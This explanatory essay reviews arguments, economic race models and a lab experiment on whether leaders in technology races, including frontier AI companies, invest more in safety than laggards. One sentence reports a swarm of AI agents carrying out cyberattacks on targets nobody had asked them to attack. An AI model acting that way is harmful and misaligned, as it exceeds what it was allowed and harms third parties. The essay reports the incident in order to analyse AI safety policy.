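# Do the leaders of a technology race invest more in safety than the laggards? Evidence from other industries

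## The claim and how it can be tested

In a technology race, several firms or countries each try to be first with a new technology because coming first is worth more than coming second. Aircraft makers raced to sell the first jet airliners, drug companies raced to produce Covid-19 vaccines, and a handful of companies are now racing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The leader is the firm that is ahead, whether measured by time, capability or sales. A laggard is a competitor that is behind the leader on the same measure and still trying to catch up. The lead is the gap between the leader and the next competitor.

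Some people who worry about AI hope that the leader of the race will be the careful one. If they are right, helping a conscientious company or country get ahead and stay ahead makes AI safer, and a worried engineer can do good by joining the front-runner. Otherwise, these efforts may mostly speed up the race. The AI industry is too young for its own history to show whether they are right, but other industries have had leaders and laggards for decades, and accidents to compare.

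### A lead as something to spend

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, states the claim most plainly. It describes the United States and China racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It argues roughly that developers will at some point have systems they are not sure they can control. The prudent course may then be to stop for six months and look for better assurances, or to move a large share of computing power into alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. A country with a two-year lead could "cash in" some of that lead for safety and still arrive first. If its lead were only two months, a six-month delay would put it four months behind, so it would press on and hope.

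Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the same image in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that democracies would gain a buffer of a few years if they denied authoritarian countries the chips needed for powerful AI, and that they could "spend" this buffer on building it more carefully.

Both essays are about countries. For companies, the closest written version is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model that can replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control, or until it no longer believes it has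 a significant lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in this position. This is a weakness in the idea, because a developer that cannot see how far behind its rivals are may behave as if the race were close when it isn't.

The other half of the claim, that firms which are behind cut corners, rests on an argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). Suppose several companies are working on similar systems, and each prefers a higher place to a lower one. Speed is then worth more to each than it would be to a company working alone, so each puts less into safety. If one company now cuts its safety work to go faster, the others can expect to finish lower, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. People in the field call this a race to the bottom.

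That argument applies to every racer, including the leader. To distinguish leaders from laggards, it must add that a firm with a long lead can give up some speed without losing its place, while a firm that is behind or barely ahead cannot. The laggard may also have less to lose from a gamble, since it would probably lose the race without one.

Anthropic has reasoned about itself in much this way. An earlier version of its policy, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark to Time magazine that appears in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous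 AI development*. (The current policy leaves the company free to pause anyway, and in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it did hold back the general release of new advanced models.)

A leader might also help by setting an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies take more interest in the practice. Amodei thinks this works from any position, but more strongly when the company is ahead. Amodei grants in the same passage that being ahead also accelerates the field. So a leader could be careful with its own models and still, on balance, leave everyone else with less time.

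### The rival claims

Success can make a firm complacent. After years in front without a serious accident, managers may take the clean record as proof that their precautions are sufficient or even excessive, and start to trim them. If customers have few alternatives, the leader also loses less business after a safety lapse than a challenger would. A challenger has to win over people who have never heard of it, and may well try to do so by being conspicuously safe.

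A second possibility is that the leader got ahead by taking risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building human-level AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so those willing to drop safety may arrive first. On this view, a firm's lead is, if anything, evidence that it is not cautious. The hopeful claim could still hold if a firm took risks to get ahead and then became careful, but the people and habits that put it in the lead would have to change just when they had succeeded.

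Followers can learn from the leader's accidents. The leader meets each new hazard first, and a competitor a year behind can read the investigation. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Such learning depends on the leader disclosing what went wrong, the follower having time to act on it, and the world surviving the first accident.

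Finally, a firm's rank may matter much less than the rules it faces. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that regulations shape what the market rewards. Karpf objects to letting the AI industry police itself, especially because the company proposing a slower pace is the one Karpf judges to be winning the race. A safety floor is the minimum level of safety that a regulator or an industry body enforces on every firm. Where the floor is high and inspectors are strict, leader and laggard may take much the same safety measures, and knowing a firm's rank would do little to help predict them.

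The two camps agree more on this last point than they appear to. Amodei applies the idea of a buffer to the contest between democracies and autocracies, and leaves the race between companies to industry standards and regulation. Anthropic likewise writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes *each* company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and makes no exception for the leader. The two camps still disagree about how much a lead is worth where minimum standards are low or missing.

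### When safety pays for itself

The effect of rank should also depend on the safety-performance trade-off, which is how much speed, capability or money a competitor must give up to be safer. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) is one of several formal models that combine this trade-off with the racers' positions. If the trade-off is slight, even a desperate laggard has little reason to skimp on safety. For example, an AI coding assistant that deletes its customers' files is both dangerous and a bad product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues more generally that safety investments are hard to separate from quality improvements, so for many types of accident, fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in safety.

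The same work nonetheless concludes that frontier AI companies neglect research on possible catastrophes. The most likely reason for the difference is an externality, meaning harm to people other than the firm that caused it and its customers. An airliner crash mostly kills the airline's own passengers and crew, and other travellers hear about it before they next book a ticket. If someone used an AI model to start a pandemic, nearly all the people killed would never have paid for the model, and no customer boycott could have made the company account for the danger beforehand.

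*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), another formal model, treats the contest with rivals and the externality, meaning the harm a firm might cause to strangers, as separate reasons for going too fast. A comfortable lead relieves a firm of pressure from rivals but doesn't make it bear that harm. A leader may therefore have room to be cautious but no reason to be, unless its managers care about those strangers or a court or regulator makes the firm pay for the harm.

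### Four meanings of leading

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard asks what it means for a country to "lead in AI": on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long? The same questions apply to firms. A firm can lead in technology, with a product that others cannot yet match, or in market share. It can also lead in finances, with higher profits and more cash, or in experience, with more years spent building or operating the technology.

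The company that leads in technology often doesn't lead in other ways, such as profits or research experience. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google seemed far behind in technology, according to Situational Awareness. But Google had an enormously profitable advertising business and had been doing AI research since before OpenAI existed. A test of whether the leader was more careful that winter would therefore depend on which company was counted as the leader.

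Each kind of lead could also affect safety in a different way. A technological lead gives a firm time to test, and healthy finances pay for inspectors and spare parts. A firm with a large market share has a large reputation to lose, and one with long experience has learned what tends to go wrong. The AI claim is mainly about a technological lead of some months or years. Evidence that profitable firms have fewer accidents would support the part of the claim about money, but it would not show whether a firm will hold back a finished product because its rivals are a year behind.

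### Investment and outcomes

Safety investment is money, time or performance that a firm gives up to lower the chance or severity of harm. Safety outcomes are events that can be counted afterwards, such as accidents, deaths, recalls or violations. The claim is that leaders invest more, but most studies have data only on outcomes.

Safety investment is harder to study than accidents, largely for practical reasons. Governments investigate crashes and publish the results, but few companies publish what they spend on safety, and many could not work it out if they tried. A better braking system is partly a safety measure and partly a selling point, and there is no obvious way to divide its cost between the two. The most interesting kind of investment, delaying a launch, may not appear in the accounts at all. Still, researchers can sometimes find out when a car maker fitted a device or how many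 people took part in a drug trial.

Safety outcomes depend on skill, luck and other people's behaviour as well as investment, so a firm can spend heavily on the wrong precaution, or spend nothing and still avoid accidents for years. It helps to ask what each claim predicts about both investment and outcomes.

| If this is true | Safety investment | Safety outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A lead pays for caution | Rises as the lead grows, falls as rivals close in | Leaders have fewer accidents for the same amount of activity |
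| Leaders grow complacent | Shrinks over long spells in front | A good record that gets worse |
| Risk-taking produced the lead | Low in the years before a firm takes the lead | Accidents bunch around the overtaking |
| Followers learn from the leader's accidents | Followers pay less for the same protection | Followers start out safer than the leader did at the same stage |
| Rules matter more than rank | Most firms stay close to the legal minimum | Accident rates shift when the rules do |

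In the fourth row, the follower spends less on safety than the leader but is safer. A researcher who had only the accident figures would probably conclude that the follower took more care.

### Traps in the accident figures

Serious accidents are rare, so accident rates are very noisy. For example, two imaginary airlines might each make a million flights, the first with a true rate of one fatal accident per five million flights and the second with twice that rate. If accidents strike independently, the first has about an 82% chance of having no fatal accident, and the second about 67%. In roughly six comparisons out of ten, the two airlines would have the same number of accidents, and in about one out of eight, the safer airline would have the worse record. More years of data help, but over those years the airlines will have changed their aircraft and managers, and perhaps their places in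 the ranking.

Bigger firms also have more exposure (more flights, miles or patients), so raw incident counts make almost any market leader look dangerous. Dividing by exposure corrects for this, but the choice of divisor can determine which firm looks safer. Much of the danger in flying comes at take-off and landing, so an airline that specialises in long flights will look better per mile than per flight.

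Incident counts also depend on how thoroughly a firm reports. A careful firm looks for problems and encourages its staff to report them, so it may record more incidents than a careless firm even when it has fewer. Deaths are much harder to overlook than minor incidents, so death counts allow a fairer comparison, but they are also far smaller and therefore noisier.

If the law requires every car maker to fit the same safety equipment, a comparison of leaders and laggards may show no difference, but we would learn little from this about how the same companies would behave without the law. This matters for AI because AI firms have had a good deal of freedom to set their own standards.

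Even a well-established correlation between leading and safety might have a common cause. Good management could produce both high profits and few accidents, and then giving a badly run firm a bigger lead would not make it safer. The best test is to follow the same firm as its position changes, ideally for reasons unrelated to how well it is run.

Past risk-taking is harder to detect, because firms whose risks ended in disaster have often gone out of business. Suppose ten firms each take a shortcut with a 50% chance of disaster, and disaster ruins five of them. The other five now lead the industry and have had no disasters. Anyone who compared them with a few slower competitors might conclude that leaders are careful, even though all ten firms were reckless. An accident can also make a firm lose its lead, so a ranking made afterwards lists it among the laggards and makes laggards look dangerous.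 A fair test has to rank firms by their position before any accident and include the firms that failed.

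## What economic models predict for leaders and followers

Economists and political scientists have modelled how a leader and a laggard would behave in a race for a dangerous technology. Their models reduce the race to a few quantities, such as the size of the lead, and assume that each competitor does whatever serves it best given what the others are doing. The predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice. These predictions are only as reliable as their assumptions, and they are not evidence about real firms. But they show what would have to be true for a leader to be careful, and some of those conditions are easy enough to look for in an industry.

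### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, and otherwise the AI causes a disaster. At a safety level of 0.4, for example, the chance of disaster is 60%.

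A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader has picked a safety level s. The runner-up can concede or overtake.

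If the runner-up concedes, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s. The runner-up values a rival's success at 1 − e, so conceding is worth (1 − e) × s.

To overtake, the runner-up has to cut safety enough to make up the whole lead, which leaves its safety just under s − lead. It would then win, and its probability of success would be about s − lead, so overtaking is worth almost that much.

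Overtaking is therefore the better choice if

s − lead > (1 − e) × s

which rearranges to s > lead / e.

If the leader chooses more safety than lead / e, the runner-up gains by cutting its own safety to overtake. The leader would then do better to cut its safety and get back in front, and the runner-up would cut again, until the leader's safety fell to lead / e. At that level the runner-up no longer gains by cutting, and going lower would expose the leader to more risk for no benefit. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and lead / e.

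If e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The runner-up gets 0.2 whether it concedes (half of 0.4) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2), so it has no reason to cut safety. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the runner-up would get 0.3 by conceding and almost 0.4 by overtaking. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can choose total safety without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

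Emery-Xu, Park and Trager showed in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023) that the runner-up's own safety is 1 − e times the leader's. Their model includes this one as a special case.

| Enmity | Lead | Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
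| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

In this model, a leader can give up some of its lead to be safer, and the enmity between competitors (e) determines how much safety it gains per unit of lead. At maximum enmity, the runner-up is willing to drop every precaution, so the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. At e = 0.5, the runner-up keeps some precautions because it also fears a disaster, so each unit of lead allows the leader two units of safety. Halving the enmity between two competitors therefore increases the leader's safety as much as doubling the lead.

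The leader is safer than the runner-up in every row, including the row with an 80% chance of disaster. So if an industry's leader has a better safety record than its competitors, that fits the model, but we can infer little from it about whether the race is safe.

The number of teams matters because it affects the lead. If capabilities vary at random, the top two teams will usually be closer together in a race of five than in a race of two. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five when e = 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

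The result depends on the strong assumptions that adding safety lowers performance by exactly as much as it raises protection, that the team with the highest score always wins, and that the losers' safety doesn't matter because they never finish. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster is equally bad for every team, since each gets a payoff of 0.

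### What competitors know about each other

A leader can only act on its lead if it knows that it has one. Armstrong and colleagues also solve their model for teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, whatever their rank. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and a highly capable team takes more care because it infers that it is probably ahead.

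With two teams and the same numbers as before, the average chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability, 67% if both teams know both, and 78% if each team knows only its own. When enmity is high and capabilities are widely spread, however, full information is the most dangerous of the three. Having no information is never the most dangerous, which counts against the hope that a leader's knowledge of its position will make the race safer.

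Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to this model. Two states compete for a military technology, and the one with the better performance (again capability minus safety) is more likely, but not certain, to win. The size of its advantage depends on what they call decisiveness. If a race is not very decisive, cutting safety for a bit of extra performance hardly improves a state's chances, so neither state cuts much. If it is very decisive, the smallest edge settles the outcome and the model reduces to the one above.

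When two states in this model learn each other's capabilities, the race eases if they are far apart, but both cut safety sharply if they are nearly level. The first effect is larger in most of the races that Emery-Xu and colleagues consider, so openness reduces the average risk. When decisiveness is high, the second effect is larger and openness increases the risk. In the case they plot, this switch happens at the level of decisiveness where a performance advantage of 0.2 gives a state about a 77% chance of winning.

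They illustrate this with the American belief in a "missile gap". In the late 1950s the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own in a hurry. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States was leading but behaved like a laggard because it believed it was one. The episode is suggestive at best, since the figures measure how quickly the United States built missiles and don't directly measure its precautions, and the researchers chose their cases to illustrate the model. It still points to a problem for anyone testing the claim on other industries, because managers act on the rank they believe their firm holds, which may differ from the rank historians see in hindsight.

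Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. The loser may run dangerous tests before the race is over, as both superpowers did with rockets. Each state's precautions then slow only itself, while its rival's carelessness can undo part of the benefit, so both states take fewer precautions. If each state's safety counts equally and enmity is 0.5, safety falls by a quarter in the version where neither state knows its capability. Most industries resemble this kind of race more than one where only the winner's safety matters, because aircraft makers and drug companies that finish second also sell products.

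### Laggards that gamble and laggards that give up

In both of those models, someone always deploys the technology immediately. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets the competitors wait. Two states progress gradually, and partly by luck, through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying the most powerful version carries the greatest risk of a disaster that harms both states, unless the state has reached the third level, where it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause one.

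A laggard that waits will probably lose. If it deploys its crude version now, it might win, but it might also cause a disaster. To simplify the choice, suppose the laggard is certain to lose if it waits. Losing does it a harm of e, a disaster does it a harm of 1, and winning does it no harm. Suppose also that its crude version has a 19% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster, a value that Stafford and colleagues use in one of their examples. Deploying then lowers the laggard's expected harm by 0.19 × e, because a win spares it the defeat, and raises it by 0.11 × (1 − e), because a disaster replaces a defeat that was coming anyway.

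At e = 0.3, the laggard holds off because the gain from gambling is about 0.06 and the loss about 0.08. At e = 0.5, the gain rises to about 0.10 and the loss falls to about 0.06, so it gambles. If the crude version had only a 5% chance of winning, the laggard would hold off even at e = 0.5. A laggard becomes reckless only when there is both hostility and a realistic chance of winning, and the full model gives the same pattern.

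When a laggard catches up, the shared risk can fall or rise, depending on whether the laggard was already racing. A hostile, capable laggard races even when it is behind. Once it catches up, it can match the performance of its old, crude version with one it understands better. In the same example, this cuts the chance of disaster on each attempt from 11% to 1%, so the shared risk falls. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much chance, stays out of the race while it is behind. If it catches up, it joins in, and the shared risk rises.

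The leader's behaviour depends on the laggard's. A leader that expects the laggard to deploy something dangerous may deploy early itself, to win before the laggard can cause a disaster. An observer might attribute such risk-taking by a leader with a clear advantage to arrogance.

A laggard can also be the first to hold back. At an enmity of 0.3, Stafford and colleagues find that both states deploy their most powerful versions if doing so carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can stay out while the leader deploys a weaker version. Above 20%, the leader can wait as well. (Where the model allows several outcomes, they report the least risky, so real competitors could do worse.) A modest safety improvement that cuts the chance of disaster from 21% to 16%, for example, could therefore increase the danger by tempting both states to deploy.

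*The IAEA Solution* describes a possible bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, whether the bargain holds depends on how far ahead the leader is.

Economists had studied the same temptation in ordinary commercial research. Luís Cabral's *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (2003) models firms that choose between safe and risky projects with the same average progress, and gives conditions under which the leader chooses the safe project and the laggard the risky one. Similarly, a football team that is a goal down may send its goalkeeper forward for a late corner, because it is already losing and conceding again would matter little.

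As a rough example, suppose a laggard is one unit behind and each firm's progress follows a bell curve. If both firms choose projects with a standard deviation of 0.5, the laggard has about an 8% chance of finishing ahead. If it switches to a project with the same expected progress but a standard deviation of 2, its chance rises to about 31%. The leader would hurt its own chances by doing the same, because the laggard's chance would then rise to about 36%.

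In *Go for Broke or Play It Safe?* (2007), Axel Anderson and Cabral modelled such a contest over time. Patient competitors play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is far ahead, even if one has a narrow lead.

A risky project in this sense need not endanger anyone. A drug company that bets on an unfashionable molecule may waste a lot of money without harming patients. The theory applies to safety only when the gamble involves skipping tests or deploying something poorly understood, and when a disaster would not leave the laggard much worse off than losing the race would.

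### Reputation and the limits of liability

None of these race models includes customers or courts. Two older strands of economics do, but they rank firms by profits and assets, and technology plays no direct part in the ranking.

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), asked why a firm would keep its quality up when buyers cannot check it before they pay. Their answer was that the firm earns a premium above its costs for as long as buyers trust it, and cheating brings a one-off saving but ends the premium. For example, at an interest rate of 5%, a premium of $10 million a year is worth $200 million today, so a firm earning it would lose more than it saved by skipping $50 million of safety work. A competitor with a premium of $1 million a year, worth $20 million, would gain by skipping the same work.

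Under this theory, a profitable leader is more careful than a struggling laggard. But the leader's caution depends on customers noticing a lapse, blaming the right firm and being able to switch to another. If buyers cannot tell which firm caused an accident, a firm keeps its premium even if it is careless.

Carl Shapiro, in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), extended the analysis to new firms. An unknown firm cannot charge the premium yet, so it has to sell good products cheaply at first and recover the money later. A new entrant with patient investors therefore has a strong reason to be careful, since nearly all its reward lies in the future, while one that expects to run out of cash soon has almost no reason to be. On this reasoning, a firm's care depends more on how long it expects to survive than on whether it is behind in sales.

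Legal liability gives firms a further reason to take care, but only up to the value of their assets, as Steven Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It is worth buying because it prevents $10 million of expected harm. A firm with more than $1 billion in assets would have to pay for all the harm, so it buys the precaution. A firm with $100 million in assets doesn't buy it, because the firm can lose at most $100 million and the precaution would save it only $1 million on average.

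A financial leader has more to lose in an accident than a poorer competitor, so it should take more care, other things being equal. But a large enough disaster would do far more harm than even the richest firm in the industry could pay for. If an accident would do a trillion dollars of harm, a firm worth $100 billion has ten times as much to lose as a firm worth $10 billion, but that is only a tenth of the harm, so it still takes far too little care. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes this problem in a model of AI companies, each of which bears only part of the harm that an unsafe system does to society.

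### Pausing, hidden progress and the number of firms

The talk of slowing AI development in 2026 prompted several new models, including one closely relevant to firms' rank in the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety benchmark, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a steady pace slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the benchmark.

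In this model, only the leader's position affects the danger. A follower can race as fast as it likes without adding risk until it draws level. So in the outcome that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower races while the leader waits. If the benchmark is not too far behind, the leader pauses until the benchmark catches up. If it is far behind, the pause would be so long that the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the risk.

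Pacing is possible only if racing is dangerous enough. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of the safety benchmark, with the firms' top speed set at 1. When both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β, because each one's progress hurts the other. Pacing can hold if the danger, which is in effect the rate at which disasters strike in a race, is at least (1 − g) × (α − β). But if its rival is racing anyway, a firm that slows down gives up some of its own gains and is still hurt by the rival's progress, so racing can also hold at any danger up to (1 − g) × α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 pacing cannot last, above 1 the two firms will not race, and in between either outcome is possible.

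In that middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do. In one example, with a danger of 0.9, the leader starts slightly ahead of the follower and level with the safety benchmark. If it expects the follower to slow down after catching up, it slows down too. If it expects the follower to race regardless, it races, because racing would earn it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3396 for slowing down until the follower catches up.

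Hidden progress makes restraint harder. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so rivals may learn of an advance only after a delay. During that delay, a firm that has secretly stopped pacing gains a lead equal to the delay times 1 − g. With g = 0.5 and a delay of one year, the lead is half a year of full-speed development. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger is moderate, firms keep pacing only when the delay is below some limit.

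*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm would rather stop second. When a firm needs time to find out whether its rival has stopped, this preference can keep both firms racing. Choi and colleagues find a similar but milder problem with product launches. If two firms' systems are similar, the second to launch can learn from the other's experience whether its own system is safe, but the first gets a larger share of the market. When the systems are unlikely to be dangerous, both firms may launch too early. As the danger grows, each waits for the other to launch, and eventually neither does. A follower that looks cautious may therefore just be waiting to learn from its competitor's launch.

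The other 2026 models mostly treat firms as identical, so they show little about how leaders and followers differ, but they do examine the effect of the number of firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above the human level.) Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, and can also make the result safer, but only when there are few enough firms. In the calibrated example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. The 75% is an assumption used to calibrate the example, so only the direction of the change is very informative.

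### Where the models disagree

Armstrong and colleagues find that close races are the most dangerous, and that two evenly matched competitors with any enmity between them drive each other's safety to zero. Stafford and colleagues find that a race can become safer when a laggard draws level. The results differ mainly because the models treat catching up differently. In Armstrong's model, a smaller gap brings no new understanding of the hazards, and no competitor can wait. In Stafford's, the laggard catches up by learning, which also lets it achieve the same performance more safely. Stafford's model should therefore better fit an industry where followers catch up by studying the technology, while Armstrong's is probably the better guide if they do so by copying a design or buying more machines.

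The models also differ on whether fear of a shared disaster holds anyone back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, this fear is the only reason for restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race as though the risk were absent, however large the catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms exceeds a threshold, they race even if reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they had taken part, so they may as well try to win. A leader's pause makes the world safer only if the runner-up is harmless at its current stage and will not race past the leader.

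The models also differ on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, while Fudenberg and Koh conclude that hidden progress undermines restraint. Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot respond to a rival's restraint with its own. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch and respond to each other, so a firm that sees its rival slow down can do the same without losing ground to it.

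Models also disagree about how rivals respond when one firm holds back alone. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that rivals can either slow down or speed up. They respond to a little restraint by speeding up if the prize for winning is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps. In the paper's main example, one of three labs almost stops its research into new capabilities, and the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on such research from 50% to 35%. This achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that would follow if all three obeyed the same limit. The labs all start level in that example, so it doesn't show whether restraint by a leader would have a larger effect.

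The models disagree most about a firm that leads in money and reputation but is barely ahead in technology. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts that it will take precautions to protect its reputation, and Shavell's predicts that it will do so to protect its assets. The race models predict that it will cut precautions because a rival is about to overtake it. If accidents come to light within months and customers can leave, the firm may lose more by taking a shortcut than by finishing second. If the harm appears only years after the race is over, or falls on people who were never its customers, its reputation gives it little reason to slow down.

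## Contests and experiments in which position can be observed

Outsiders rarely know exactly how far ahead a firm believes it is, or what risks it is taking. In laboratory games and some sports, researchers can observe each decision and the competitor's position just before it. They can also compare the same person's decisions when ahead and when behind, which helps separate the effect of position from that of character.

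### An AI race with small stakes

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move took a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5. Players also earned units each round. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

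Only a player who won or tied risked a setback from choosing Unsafe, which would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

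In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. But a player could win the whole prize from a rival who always chose Safe by choosing Unsafe once, which in a nine-round race carried a risk of only 10% even when the maximum risk was 90%.

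Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. Neither prediction held, as players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time after the first round, and their choice of gambles did not predict Unsafe moves. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. However, about 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two, so the groups differed in more than their level of risk.

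The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail. They used a logistic regression on 2,888 decisions by 338 people to estimate how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe move (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe).

When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about 26% (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A player who was 50% likely to choose Unsafe when level would be 43% likely to do so when one step ahead and 57% likely when one step behind.

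This estimate controls for whether the player chose Unsafe in the first round. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113), a 21% reduction in the odds, and is no longer statistically significant. The type of regression the researchers preregistered gives a similar coefficient, −0.286 (p = 0.064). Because the result is borderline and the analysis was unplanned, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

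The rival's last move was a much stronger predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe too rose by about 83%, about the same increase as from being two steps behind.

### When a lead did not calm players

The effect of a lead also depended on the player's own last move (interaction coefficient 0.466, p = 0.011). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficients on the lead and the interaction add up to −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170, so a lead went with slightly more Unsafe play.

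| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 26% lower |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 19% higher |
| Both chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

The second and fourth rows are the least certain, because they rely on terms that were not statistically significant. Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, so the cases in which a lead seemed to make them more careful cover a minority of decisions. On average, leaders in this game were no more careful than laggards. When Fernández Domingos and Han left out the interactions and estimated one average effect of position, it was slightly positive (0.106 without the first-round control and 0.065 with it), but not significant at the usual level in either case.

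One reason is that players get ahead by taking risks. Both players take the same number of turns and Unsafe moves go further, so the player in front is always the one who has chosen Unsafe more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The rules guarantee the direction of that gap, so it isn't evidence of how people react to being ahead. Comparing winners with losers can be misleading, because winners would look more reckless even if every player became careful after taking the lead.

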